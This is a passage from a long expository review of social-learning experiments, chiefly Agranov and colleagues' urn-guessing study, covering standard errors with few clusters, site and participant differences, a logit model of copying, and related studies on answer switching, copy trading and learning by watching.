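Having only three sessions in a treatment is a problem because the usual formula estimates how much sessions vary from their distance to their own treatment's average. Each session pulls an average of three towards itself, so the sessions look more alike than they are. If all eleven sessions were the same size and varied equally, the formula would understate the variance by about 20 percent on average, even after its standard correction. Correcting for this would raise the standard error of the 5-point gap from 2.8 points to about 3.1.

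The next table shows how this affects the three main results. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the treatment made no difference. The third column uses the published standard errors and the t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sessions, a common choice with few clusters. The last column uses the larger standard errors.

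| Outcome | Gain from visible guesses | P-value | P-value with larger standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 5.1 points | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Agreement within the group | 9.5 points | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Majority is right | 3.8 points | 0.04 | 0.06 |

There is good evidence that visible guesses make people agree, but only suggestive evidence that they make people more accurate. The published standard error gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy of about one point worse to eleven points better. Any harmful effect is unlikely, but it is still possible that there is no effect.

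MacKinnon prefers recalculating the estimate with each cluster left out in turn, and finds in simulations that this method is almost always more reliable than the usual formula. In this experiment, it would also show whether the result depends on a single signals-only session.

The experiment's preregistration is little help in judging the comparison between signals alone and signals plus actions, because its public text does not include that comparison or a plan for analysing it. In *Social Learning in Groups*, Agranov, Strack and Tamuz (2018) registered general aims, such as finding out how fast groups learn and whether their members converge on the same action. They planned 20 to 100 participants per treatment and listed group size, signal precision and available information as things they would vary. Part of the entry is not public, so the full plan may be more specific.

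### Two universities

Agranov and colleagues had run four of the signals-and-actions sessions, with 64 people, in a laboratory at the University of California in San Diego when the pandemic closed it. They ran the other four, with 88 people, and all three signals-only sessions online at Ohio State University. The two treatments therefore differ in more than the visible guesses. Players at home may be more distracted than those in a laboratory, and students at the two universities may differ.

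In reply, Agranov and colleagues compared the two sites within the signals-and-actions treatment. Accuracy, agreement and individual behaviour were all very similar, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because with four sessions at each site, even a 5-point difference would probably not have been significant, and 5 points is the size of the effect they are defending.

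Their check also covers only players who could see guesses. Working from home might matter more for players who must do all the counting themselves, since distracted players who see guesses can follow the majority. Comparing only the seven online sessions would remove the difference in location, but the result would be even less precise, with four sessions against three.

The participants in the two groups also differed. Science and engineering majors made up 21 percent of the signals-only group and 31 percent of the other group. The signals-only group solved slightly fewer puzzles on average, 3.4 compared with 3.7. Oddly, the paper reports that a smaller share of them counted as low-IQ, 40 percent compared with 47 percent.

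These differences explain only a small part of the gap. By the paper's estimates, a science major was about 2 points more likely to guess correctly than other students, so a 10-point difference in their numbers is worth about 0.2 points. A difference of 0.3 puzzles is worth less than one point. When Agranov and colleagues allowed for puzzle scores, gender, major, overconfidence and taste for risk, the estimated gap fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 2.9. It is then no longer significant even at the 10 percent level. (Strictly, this is the gap for someone who solved no puzzles, but the estimate hardly changes with the score.)

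They also used matching, estimating each participant's probability of being in the signals-and-actions treatment from their characteristics and then pairing each of the 82 signals-only participants with a similar person from the other treatment. This left 70 people out. Players who saw others' guesses still did better.

Agranov and colleagues report that participants in the matched sample did better than the full sample *in both treatments* and came close to the Bayesian benchmark. But the matching procedure they describe keeps all 82 signals-only participants, so that group's success rate cannot have changed. The published results may come from a different procedure, since a figure caption refers to an "exact matched sample" and exact matching would discard people who have no close counterpart. The matched comparison should be given little weight until this discrepancy is resolved.

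Matching can correct only for measured characteristics, and effort was not measured. If a careful player is right 88 percent of the time and an idle one 50 percent, about eleven extra idle players among the 82 would produce the whole 5-point gap. Comparing majors and puzzle scores would not identify a few inattentive students in an online session.

In the second round, the guesses on the screen are no better than chance, so a difference between the treatments would suggest that the players themselves differed. The share who chose optimally was about 84 percent in both treatments, whereas eleven extra idle players would have lowered the signals-only figure by about five points. The two groups therefore seem to have started out about equally able and willing to read eight balls. They could still have differed in persistence, which would appear only when the table got longer and counting became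 tedious.

Luck in the draws could also account for a difference of a point or so in correct guesses, because each group saw its own draws and the signals-only treatment had only about a hundred games. Luck is less of a concern for the 6-point gap on close tallies, which measures whether players chose the leading colour, whichever urn the balls came from.

### The gap that copying may not explain

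Even if the 5-point gap is real, copying may not account for all of it. Agranov and colleagues pooled the guesses from both treatments and estimated how a player's chance of being right depended on the treatment, the round, the odds supported by the balls, and the share of the other players who had been right in the previous round. With the odds and the others' success held at their medians, players in the signals-and-actions treatment were still 6 points more likely to be right. They acknowledge that neither the signals nor the others' actions directly explain this difference.

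Some of the 6 points may still come from copying. The analysis holds the quality of the others' guesses at its median, but players in the signals-only treatment never saw those guesses, while the other group saw a set that was mostly correct. The analysis also uses only the previous round's guesses, whereas players who were shown guesses could see all the earlier ones.

Stronger evidence comes from the tallies that were easy to read. Agranov and colleagues estimated how often players in each band guessed red. Their estimates imply that players who saw guesses chose the leading colour about 6 percentage points more often when it led by 15 to 26 balls, and about 3 points more often when it led by more. These estimates are imprecise, but the gap for leads of 15 to 26 is as large as the one for close tallies. Players in these bands hardly responded to how many of the others had guessed red in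 the previous round. If they weren't following the latest guesses, something else must have made them more accurate.

Agranov and colleagues also estimated how much the guesses contribute by comparing their model's predicted success rates with the Bayesian benchmark. The predictions are off by 7.5 points on average when the model uses neither balls nor guesses. Including the balls reduces this to 4.5 points, and adding others' guesses reduces it to 3.5, so the guesses contribute about a third as much as the balls. Including the guesses improves the match from round 6 onwards but worsens it in rounds 3 to 5, by as much as 1.9 points, perhaps because the guesses visible then are based on very few balls.

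Differences between the sites or the participants could also explain the remaining gap, since the analysis does not remove them. Effort could also play a part, because players in the signals-and-actions treatment know that others see their guesses, and people may take more care when someone is watching. The design cannot separate this effect from the effect of seeing others' guesses. That would require a treatment in which some players see others' guesses but their own are hidden.

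Players might also have learned a better method from the others' guesses, which would fit the gap at large leads. But each participant stayed in one treatment for all ten games, so Agranov and colleagues could not observe whether people who had seen others' guesses still did better without them.

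## Whether people recognise a better answer and learn from it

To learn a better method from others, a player must first notice that someone else's answer is better than her own. This is hard to observe in the urn game, because a bad guess can still turn out to be correct. Experiments using questions with a definite answer show more clearly who switches, whether they switch to the better answer, and whether they can then solve the next question alone.

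### Ten questions with a right answer

Amelio (2024), in *Social Learning, Behavioral Biases and Group Outcomes*, gave people ten short questions that many people get wrong in a well-known way. As in the urn game with public signals, another person's answer added no facts, because the page contained everything needed to answer the questions. Unlike in that game, luck played no part. When two people disagreed, at least one had reasoned badly.

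Amelio recruited 1,700 people online, of whom 500 answered all ten questions and 1,200 answered a single question in groups of four. For each question, the 300 people in the main condition gave an answer, said how likely it was to be right, saw a different answer from another participant, said how likely that answer was to be right, and then decided whether to switch. The table lists the questions and how much seeing another answer changed the share of people who were right.

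| Question | Right answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 12 items make the most valuable set within a weight limit? | The best set that fits | Gain, about 12 points |
| What is £100 worth after growing 5 percent a year for 20 years? | £265 | Gain |
| Milk and a cookie cost £3.20, and the milk costs £2 more. What does the cookie cost? | 60p | Gain |
| Is heads or tails likelier on a coin flip? | Equally likely | Gain |
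| Which of two portfolios is better, when one splits the money equally but always does worse? | The other one | Not clear |
| What should you bid for a company that is worth either 20 or 120 to its seller, and half as much again to you? | 20 | Not clear |
| Which of two bank accounts, taxed at different rates, should get an extra 20 points? | The one with the lower marginal rate | Loss |
| Ann guesses that a bucket weighs 70, and the average of her guess and Bob's is 40. What does it weigh? | 40 | Loss (but see below) |
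| Which factory has more days with over 20 percent defective chairs, one that makes 45 a day or one that makes 15? | The smaller | Loss |
| Someone scores 140 on an IQ test that has an average of 100 and some random error. Is their true IQ likelier to be above or below 140? | Below | Loss, about 3 points |

These figures are not the raw changes, because people did not see a random answer. Anyone who was wrong saw the right answer, and anyone who was right saw a wrong one. On a hard question, nearly everybody would therefore see the right answer, although outside the experiment most of them would have met someone else who was wrong. Amelio corrects for this with a weighted measure. If *p* is the share of people who were right at first,

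net gain = *p* × (share who switched from wrong to right) − (1 − *p*) × (share who switched from right to wrong).

This is the change we would expect if each person met one other person at random and people who agreed kept their answers. Amelio (2023) specified the measure before collecting any data, in a preregistration with the same title.

The formula has a simpler form. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong person switches after seeing the right answer, and *b* the chance that a right person switches after seeing a wrong one. The net gain is then

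*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

Seeing another answer helps if and only if people who are wrong give up their answers more readily than people who are right. The share of people who know the answer at the start, *p*, affects the size of the gain or loss but not its direction. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter, seeing one other person's answer can raise that share by at most 25 percentage points. The 12-point gain on the weight-limit question is nearly half of that.

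On the IQ question, 7 percent of all participants switched to the right answer and 10 percent switched away from it. About 41 percent must have been right at first for these figures to produce a loss of three points. That means people who started with the right answer gave it up about 24 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for people who started with the wrong one.

Participants more often kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one than copied a wrong answer. Across the ten questions, about 39 percent had a wrong answer, saw the right one and kept their own. They may have had no way of telling which was better, but people also discount others' information when its quality is not in doubt. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,489 people responded 17 percent less to a partner's information than to their own, even though the information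 they received was complete and accurate.

The even split between gains and losses is weak evidence of how often seeing others' answers helps in general, because it depends on which questions were chosen. Amelio started with fifteen questions and left out five. Two had answers that involved chance, and two had a better answer that anyone could recognise on seeing it. The fifth was the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. It was left out because everyone in a pilot study had switched answers. Only about 9 percent of people solve that task alone, according to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, so nearly everyone in the pilot had probably seen the right answer and accepted it. Including the last three questions would probably have made the results look more favourable to copying.

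### Why people prefer some wrong answers

Amelio uses relative confidence to explain the differences between questions. Relative confidence is a person's confidence in their own answer minus their confidence in the answer they see. Someone who gives their own answer an 80 percent chance of being right and the other answer 30 percent has a relative confidence of 50 points. People who switched to the other answer had much lower relative confidence than people who did not.

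In the model behind the experiment, a person with confidence *c* in their own answer and *o* in the other one switches with probability

*γ* × *o*² ÷ (*o*² + *c*²),

where *γ* is their general readiness to switch. If they trust both answers equally, the fraction is one half. If they trust their own answer twice as much, it falls to one fifth. Suppose that on some question people with the right answer trust both answers equally, while people with the wrong answer trust their own twice as much. The right people will then switch two and a half times as often as the wrong ones, and accuracy will fall.

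For each question, Amelio calculated the correlation between relative confidence and being right. Seeing another answer generally helped more on questions where this correlation was higher, and hurt where it was clearly negative. Confidence in one's own answer predicted these effects less well. On the milk and cookie question, for example, many people wrongly answer £1.20, but they often abandon it when they see 60p.

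A person who has just rated two answers will usually choose the one they rated higher, so it is not surprising that relative confidence predicts switching. Asking for the ratings may also have affected the choice, as Amelio acknowledges. It is harder to explain why people trust the wrong answer more on some questions than on others. Amelio sorted the questions by difficulty, by whether people chose from a list or gave a number, and by whether wrong answers clustered around one tempting mistake, but none of these separated the questions with gains from those with losses.

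For the bucket question, it is unclear whether the correlation is positive or negative, and whether the effect was a gain or a loss. The paper's introduction lists it as one of the four losses, but a later passage reports a gain in the main condition and a loss only in a second condition, where people saw how confident others had been in the answer. I think the loss is more likely to be correct. The line that Amelio fitted through the ten questions implies a loss even when relative confidence is unrelated to being right. The paper attributes this mainly to the bucket question, and a gain on that question would be unlikely to pull the line down.

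In the second condition, 200 people saw the median confidence of those who had given the other answer, instead of estimating how likely that answer was to be right. The results were very similar, so seeing other people's confidence did not help participants much to find the right answer. This makes sense if people who make a tempting mistake are also sure of it.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* supports this with another experiment, in which participants answered anonymously and could revise after seeing others' answers, as in the Delphi method of consulting experts. It defines a tricky question as one that people are likely to answer confidently but wrongly, which is different from a difficult question. A group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. Most of the learning came from people who had been willing to say they were undecided.

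Reasonable people can make confident mistakes. In the simulations in *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026), agents choose repeatedly between options and become more confident as their choices succeed. Only about 3 percent of their early choices were wrong, but average confidence in these was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.98 for correct ones. If others treat confidence as a sign of competence, a poor option that succeeds early by luck can spread.

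### Groups of four

The remaining 1,200 participants answered either the IQ question or the milk and cookie question. Amelio put them in groups of four in which two members had started with the right answer and two with a wrong one. All four saw one another's answers and stated confidence and could then change their own answers. They repeated this for three rounds.

In the first round, the loss on the IQ question was about twice as large as before, and the gain on the cookie question was about three times as large. After the third round, roughly 15 percent of groups had no member who was right about IQ, and another 30 percent had only one. About 35 percent still had two, and the remaining 20 percent or so had improved. The average number of right members per group therefore fell from two to between 1.6 and 1.8. On the cookie question, no group lost the right answer altogether, and only about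 2 percent were left with a single right member.

A majority vote can cancel independent errors when most people are right, but these groups started evenly divided, so the outcome depended on which answer was more persuasive. Outside the experiment, groups will often start with an uneven split, and a large initial majority may matter more than persuasiveness. The group results also cover only two questions, one that had already shown a gain and one that had already shown a loss.

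### Answers that people can check

Checking that the cookie costs 60p takes a few seconds. The milk then costs £2.60 and the total is £3.20, whereas a cookie at £1.20 would bring the total to £4.40. Similarly, in the weight-limit question, someone who doesn't know how to find the best set of items can still add up two sets and see which is worth more.

Psychologists say a problem like this has high *demonstrability*. *The more the merrier* defines this to mean that people who failed to solve the problem are likely to recognise a correct solution when someone else proposes it. A group is then likely to reach the right answer if even one member has it, which researchers call "truth wins".

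People cannot check the IQ question this way. Far more people have a true IQ slightly below 140 than slightly above it, so a score of 140 comes more often from someone a little less able who was lucky on the test. To recognise that "below" is right, people need the same idea they would need to solve the question themselves. Without it, "equally likely" seems fairer, and someone who says "below" seems to be doubting the test for no reason. The factory question is also hard to check without knowing that small samples vary more than large ones.

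This explanation is plausible, but the ten questions cannot establish it. Amelio considers only the weight-limit and cookie questions checkable. Both showed gains, but so did the coin and growth questions. If checkability made no difference, the two checkable questions would both be among the four that showed gains about 13 percent of the time. Anyone with a calculator could arguably check the growth question too, and counting it as checkable would lower the chance to about 3 percent. But classifying questions after seeing the results provides only weak evidence. A better test would keep the question the same and vary how easy its answer is to check.

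People can also give each other reasons if they are allowed to talk. In the research that *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reviews, about 9 percent of answers to the Wason task were correct when people worked alone, compared with 70 percent when groups discussed it. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* reports that the strength of the argument, rather than the speaker's confidence or the mere appearance of the right answer, predicts whether a majority changes its mind. Someone who understood the IQ question could perhaps explain it to the rest of the group, but participants in the online experiment could show only an answer and a level of confidence, and players in the urn game could show only a colour.

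### What traders copied

Even when people can't check an answer, they may be able to check how well the person who gave it has done in the past. *When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) studied this on eToro, a website where people traded mainly currencies. Users could choose to *mirror* another trader, and the site then automatically copied that trader's trades into their accounts. They could see each trader's average return over the past 30 days and how many people were mirroring them.

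The data cover 164,634 traders between April and October 2013, 73 percent of whom mirrored someone. Users overwhelmingly chose popular traders to mirror. Joseph and colleagues put popularity and past performance on comparable scales and estimated how much each affected this choice, finding a coefficient of 15.7 for popularity and 0.34 for performance. Popular traders performed hardly better than others, as the correlation between a trader's popularity and recent returns averaged 0.11.

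Users who mirrored others lost an average of 0.61 percent on each mirrored trade and 0.07 percent on each trade they chose themselves. Users who never mirrored anyone roughly broke even. Joseph and colleagues think that people who trade badly are more likely to turn to mirroring. That would explain part of the gap between the two groups of users, but not why mirrored trades did worse than the same users' own trades.

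The popularity coefficient probably overstates how much users cared about popularity. The analysis compared each trader a user mirrored with one the user did not mirror and may never have seen. The site's front page listed top-ranked traders, so some users may simply have chosen from the traders they could see.

It is also unclear whether users would have done better by following performance. Joseph and colleagues found that a trader's past returns did not predict future returns. If so, a user who always mirrored the past month's most successful trader would have been following luck rather than skill. In their simulations, cutting the weight on popularity relative to performance by 10 percent raised average returns by 6.6 percent. But the simulated traders have short runs of good and bad results, which makes recent performance worth following for a while. The advice to follow performance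 depends on whether real traders have such runs too.

Users who often changed whom they mirrored did better than those who stayed with the same traders. Reconsidering their choices may have helped, but these users may also differ in other ways.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and follow successful people when there is nothing to learn from them. In *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, players of a game searched for resources and could see one another. They were drawn towards successful players even when the resources were placed at random, though much less than when the resources followed a pattern.

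### Learning a skill or copying an answer

Someone who switches to a better answer may or may not be able to find the next one alone.

*Learning From The Skills Of Others* (Gilbert and Kogan, 2005) uses a setting close to the urn game with public signals. All information was public, and each participant saw either just the information needed to choose well or that information together with earlier players' decisions. Accurate players made small errors in both cases, while inaccurate players did much better when they could see others' decisions. Gilbert and Kogan conclude that participants learned to improve their own decision-making.

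Like Agranov and colleagues, they found that visible choices can help even when they contain no new information. They also found that the weaker players are the ones who gain, which the urn experiment could not establish. But making better decisions while seeing other people's doesn't show that someone has acquired a skill, because an inaccurate player who copies an accurate one will make smaller errors without knowing why the copied decision was good.

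Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They used three questions in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong:

- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake after 47 days, not 24.
- Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. A hundred machines make a hundred widgets in five minutes, not 100.
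- A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, not 10.

A hundred people took part, in five sessions of 20. Each person answered every question five times, first alone and then after seeing their network neighbours' previous answers, except in one session where people had no neighbours. Nobody was told which answers were correct, but each correct answer earned money. If people copied answers, they should improve over the five attempts at a question. If they also learned to distrust their first thought, they should do better on their first attempt at the next question.

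People recognised better answers but did not learn from them. Right answers spread in three of the four networks, but not in the one where people formed tight clusters. Participants with closer connections to everyone else ended up with more right answers. But first attempts did not improve from one question to the next significantly more than those of people working alone. In a University of Oregon press release, *Reliance on social groups for answers pre-empts motivation for independent analytical thinking* (2014), Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, said that when participants faced a new question, "it's as if they had learned nothing about how to solve it".

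This overstates the evidence a little. Each comparison was between 20 people in a network and 20 people alone, over three questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Rahwan and colleagues also chose questions that have no method in common, so participants could learn only a general habit of thinking twice, which may be unusually hard to pick up from a number on a screen. The urn game should be more favourable to learning a skill, because counting the balls works in every round of every game, and a player who works out that others are doing it can use it immediately.

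### Taking the answers away

Researchers can test learning more directly when the same rule applies to every problem. Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, asked 176 students to open a series of safes on a computer by putting four keys in the right order. The same hidden rule determined the order for every safe. Each student had 40 tries and earned 50 cents per safe. Some worked alone and others in groups of four. When one group member opened a safe, the software showed the solution to the members who had not. After 30 tries, the software stopped showing solutions and everyone worked alone.

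With an easy rule, group members had a 99 percent chance of opening the safe on the thirtieth try, compared with 34 percent for people who had always worked alone. By the fortieth try, after the solutions had disappeared, group members had a 57 percent chance and people who had worked alone had a 42 percent chance, a difference that could be due to chance. Group members had therefore mostly copied. At the end, they had about a 54 percent chance of stating the rule correctly, compared with 40 percent for people who had worked alone, which was also not a clear difference.

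Copying also seems to have made people think less about each solution. People working alone needed three successful combinations to have a better than even chance of knowing the rule. Group members needed seven while the group was still searching, and 23 once somebody had found the rule and was giving the others solutions. The comparison probably exaggerates this effect, because people who find several combinations alone are likely to be better at the task than the average group member, who can reach the same number by copying.

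When the rule was hard, seeing others' solutions helped people understand it. Only three of the 40 people who worked alone found the rule, while about a third of group members could state it at the end. Many people working alone opened no safes at all, so they had nothing to learn from, whereas group members benefited from one another's lucky guesses.

Most players in the urn game are closer to the easy case, because the table shows them every ball and they mainly need to count. Other people's guesses would then save them effort without teaching them much. The exceptions are players who see no point in counting, like the participant who thought no strategy could help.

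### Watching instead of doing

The experiments so far compare people who see others' answers with people who do not. Merlo and Schotter (2003), in *Learning by not doing*, instead compared two people with exactly the same information, one who had produced it and one who had only watched.

A participant chose a number from 0 to 100, and a computer opponent always chose 37. The software added a random amount between −40 and +40 to each number. The participant received 29 francs, an experimental currency, if their total was higher than the computer's and 17.2 francs otherwise. A higher number won more often but cost more. The cost in francs was the number squared divided by 500, so choosing 37 cost 2.74 francs, 50 cost 5 and 100 cost 20. The best choice was 37, though few people could have worked this out in advance.

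Thirty-one students played 75 rounds for small payments while 31 others watched silently over their shoulders. Each of the 62 then made one choice alone, for 75 times the usual stakes. The median choice was 37 among the watchers and 50 among the players. Twelve watchers and five players came within five of the best choice.

Merlo and Schotter suggest that small payments after every round led players to react to their latest result, while watchers were free to think about how the game worked. Another explanation is that only the watchers knew that what they saw would matter later. To test this, they warned both groups in a second experiment, and the medians were 42 for watchers and 44 for players. In a third, they warned only the watchers but paid them as much as the players they watched, in case earning money had made players careless. The medians were 45 and 49.

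The difference was smaller in both follow-ups, and it was never worth much money. In the first experiment it was about 23 cents in the final round, because choices fairly close to 37 earn almost as much as 37. Still, across the three experiments, the watcher made the better choice in 53 of the 81 pairs in which the two choices differed. A result at least that strong would happen by luck less than 1 percent of the time.

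How much people learned from watching depended greatly on whom they watched. Merlo and Schotter split the players in the first experiment into those who earned more than the median over the 75 rounds and those who earned less. People who watched the better players typically ended up 3 away from the best choice, and people who watched the worse players ended up 27 away. The better players themselves were typically 13.5 away, and the worse players 32 away.

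A good player may have taught by example, but could also have produced better evidence. A watcher can learn what numbers near 37 earn from someone who tries them, but not from someone who keeps trying 80. In the urn game, guesses don't affect which balls come up, so a good counter can teach only by example, and watching one may help less.

Good examples also helped in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, where participants designed virtual arrowheads. Those who saw successful designs did markedly better than those who worked alone, but seeing unsuccessful designs made no appreciable difference. Participants looked at the unsuccessful designs just as often, and simple computer strategies could benefit from them, so people failed to use the useful information they contained.

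Watching can also make people feel more skilled than they are. An article published by the Association of American Universities describes six experiments in which people repeatedly watched others perform a task, such as throwing darts. Watching often raised their confidence without improving their performance. Merlo and Schotter did not expect watching to be enough for physical skills such as flying a plane, but thought it more promising for abstract mental tasks.

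## How much weight to give others' choices

The most useful weight to give other people's choices is somewhere between ignoring them and only copying them. A player who ignores the other seven guesses has nothing to check her own count against, but if all eight players only copy, nobody is counting. Agranov and colleagues used a model that describes each player with three numbers to estimate how much weight players in the urn game actually gave to others' choices.

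### Counting and copying in one formula

In the model, a player forms a rough impression of the balls and glances at one other member of the group, picked at random, to see what that person guessed in the previous round. If she can see *n* balls, *r* of them red and *g* green, her impression of the balls is

*S* = (*r* − *g*) ÷ *n*^*ψ*.

The other person's guess, *A*, counts as +1 if it was red and −1 if it was green. She then guesses red with probability

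P(red) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*βS* + *γA*)).

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *βS* + *γA* is zero, she is equally likely to guess either colour. When it is one, she guesses red 73 percent of the time, and when it is two, 88 percent. *β* measures how strongly she responds to the balls, and *γ* measures how strongly she responds to the other person's choice. A perfect reasoner would have a *γ* of zero and a *β* so large that even the smallest lead for one colour would determine her guess.

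The third number, *ψ* (psi), controls how much she discounts a lead as the number of balls grows. If *ψ* is zero, only the lead matters, as Bayes' rule requires. If *ψ* is one, she responds to the lead as a share of all the balls, and she would hardly improve during a game because the true colour's lead averages a fifth of the balls in every round. Agranov and colleagues included *ψ* because people find a given lead less convincing when there are more balls.

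They estimated the model separately for each version of the game:

| What players could see | *β* | *γ* | *ψ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's balls | 1.02 | – | 0.57 |
| Everyone's balls and guesses | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Own balls only | 1.05 | – | 0.52 |
| Own balls and others' guesses | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

The values of *ψ* are all closer to one half than to one, so players discounted a lead roughly by the square root of the number of balls. By these estimates, a player who sees only the balls guesses red 65 percent of the time when the tally is five to three and 53 percent when it is 77 to 75, although both tallies support the red urn equally well.

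Suppose there are forty balls on the screen and red is ahead by four, 22 to 18. A player who sees only the balls guesses red 62 percent of the time. For a player who also sees guesses, *S* is 4 ÷ 40^0.63, or 0.39, and *βS* is 0.50. If the person she glances at guessed red, she guesses red 76 percent of the time, and if that person guessed green, 46 percent. When six of the seven others guessed red, her overall chance of guessing red is therefore

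6/7 × 0.76 + 1/7 × 0.46 ≈ 0.72.

When only two of the seven guessed red, it is 0.55. She does better than a player who sees only the balls if at least four of the seven guessed red, which is likely when most people have some ability to interpret the balls.

In the model, copying can also help a whole group. If the others are right 62 percent of the time, looking at one of them raises her accuracy to about 65 percent. The others then have a slightly better player to look at, and so on. If the tally stayed the same, the group would settle at about 66 percent.

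A wrong majority does not last long in this model. If all eight players guessed green in the last round although red is ahead by four, on average 46 percent will guess red in the next round, then 60 percent, then 64 percent. Unlike the players in the runaway herds described earlier, these players look at only one recent guess and give it moderate weight, so most of the mistake disappears each round.

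Dividing *γ* by *β* and allowing for *ψ* gives the influence of one other person's guess in balls. One guess sways a player as much as a lead of two balls after the first round of draws, five after the fifth and twelve after the nineteenth. The true colour's average lead in those rounds is 1.6, 8 and 30 balls, so others' guesses matter most relative to the draws in the early rounds. But the earliest guesses are the least useful, and a player who copied sensibly would ignore the ones shown in the second round.

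### Too little copying and too much

Agranov and colleagues conjecture that some weight on others' guesses always helps noisy players, and that too much eventually hurts. They leave the proof to later work, but their estimates are enough for a rough illustration. Take a game in which the true colour pulls ahead by its average of 1.6 balls every round. Keep *β* and *ψ* at the values for players who saw both balls and guesses, and change only *γ*:

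| Weight on others' guesses (*γ*) | Correct in round 6 | Correct in round 20 | Average, rounds 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 84% | 77% |
| 0.65 (the estimate) | 78% | 89% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 93% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 93% | 77% |
| Copying only | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Players with a weight of three end up very accurate, but only slowly, because the group holds on to its random first guesses. With a weight of 1.5, they start almost as fast as the real players and end up more accurate. Real games are less regular than this one, since the lead jumps around and sometimes favours the wrong urn, so the best weight could be somewhat different. But the illustration suggests that the real players copied too little.

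In the last row, each player repeats what one random other person guessed in the previous round. The first guesses come before any balls, so the balls never affect the group's guesses. The group drifts towards agreement anyway. By round 20, any two players make the same guess about 96 percent of the time, and that guess is right half the time.

The table assumes that people read the balls equally well no matter how much they copy. If copying leads them to stop counting, *β* will fall and the gains will shrink or disappear. The estimates show little sign of this. With forty balls on the screen, players in the two public-signal treatments responded almost equally to a given lead. Players who could see others' guesses responded to the balls about 11 percent more strongly than those who could not after the first round of draws, and about 7 percent less strongly after the last.

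### How far to trust the model

The model closely matches the average success rates in all four versions of the game, but Agranov and colleagues fitted it to the same data, which makes the match less impressive. In a better test, they estimated the model on groups of eight, and it correctly predicted that groups of four would do worse when everything was visible.

The formula fitted to the whole game is less accurate at the start. It predicts that about 79 percent of guesses in the second round would be optimal, but 84 percent were. People evidently judge eight balls more reliably than the formula predicts.

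A more serious doubt is that *γ* may be too high because the model may count habit as copying. Agranov and colleagues explain that the clearest evidence for *γ* comes from tied tallies, where the balls favour neither colour and only the others' guesses differ from one case to the next. But a player can agree with the others at a tie without having looked at their guesses. If red was ahead in the previous round, most people guessed red, and the latest draws levelled the score, a player who sticks with her old guess will choose red, as the others did. One participant described sticking with the previous guess when the colours were equal.

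Players in the signals-only treatment could not see any guesses, so their true *γ* is zero, and Agranov and colleagues set it to zero without estimating it. Estimating it would be a simple check, because an estimate well above zero would show how much of the 0.65 is habit.

The basic model also treats all players alike, although about a quarter of them barely responded to the balls. When Agranov and colleagues let the weights differ by puzzle score, the weight on the balls (*β*) was 1.64 for high-IQ players and 0.99 for low-IQ players, while the weight on others' choices (*γ*) was nearly the same, at 0.68 and 0.61. High-IQ players therefore gave others' choices less weight relative to the balls than low-IQ players did.

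### When guesses carry news

In the treatments so far, players could learn nothing new about the urn from each other's guesses. Agranov and colleagues also ran two treatments with private signals. In one, 80 people worked alone, and in the other, 136 people in groups of eight could also see each other's past guesses.

Players who saw only their own balls were right about 62 percent of the time, and seeing the others' guesses raised this to about 70 percent. The gain was 7.6 points, with a standard error of 1.9, and it grew from about 5 points in the first half of the game to almost 10 in the second. Both treatments took place in the San Diego laboratory, so this comparison doesn't share the main comparison's weakness of involving two universities. Players who saw everyone's balls were right about 78 percent of the time, but they took part online rather than in the laboratory.

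Error-free players would have been right about 73 percent of the time on average with only their own balls, 83 percent with the others' guesses as well, and 93 percent with everyone's balls. Real players got roughly three quarters of the possible gain from seeing guesses, although it is hard to work out other people's balls from their guesses. They also learned from later guesses as well as the opening ones. The others' guesses in the second round can reveal at most seven extra balls, but players who saw guesses were right more often in round 13 than people playing alone were in round 20, when those people had seven more balls of their own.

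The estimate of *γ* was 0.97 when the guesses contained new information and 0.65 when they were redundant, so players gave a redundant guess about two thirds of the weight they gave an informative one. This is not clearly too much for people who miscount.

### Groups of four and groups of eight

If seeing others' guesses helps people correct mistakes, seeing seven guesses should help more than seeing three. Agranov and colleagues repeated two treatments with groups of four. In one, 80 people saw all the balls and guesses. In the other, 76 people saw only their own balls and the others' guesses.

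When everything was visible, players in groups of eight were right 6.5 percentage points more often than players in groups of four, with a standard error of 2.3. But groups of eight also saw twice as many balls. By the Bayesian benchmarks, error-free players who ignored each other's guesses would gain about 6 points from the extra balls alone, so the result is what we would expect if the additional people contributed only their draws. Separating the effect of the extra balls from that of the extra guesses would require a group of four that sees balls but not guesses, which Agranov and colleagues did not include.

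When the balls were private, group size made almost no difference. Groups of eight did 0.8 points better, with a standard error of 2.2. Agranov and colleagues compare this with a theorem that two of them had proved with coauthors. Under that theorem, when error-free players can see only each other's guesses, adding players cannot raise the group's speed of learning beyond a fixed limit. They admit that the comparison is loose, because the theorem is about the very long run. Their own simulation gives error-free groups of eight an advantage of four or five points over twenty rounds, which the experiment is too small to rule out.

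The model's simpler explanation is that someone who looks at one other person's choice gets about the same help whether she picks that person from three people or from seven. To benefit from a larger group, she would have to look at how the whole group is split.

### Only one other person

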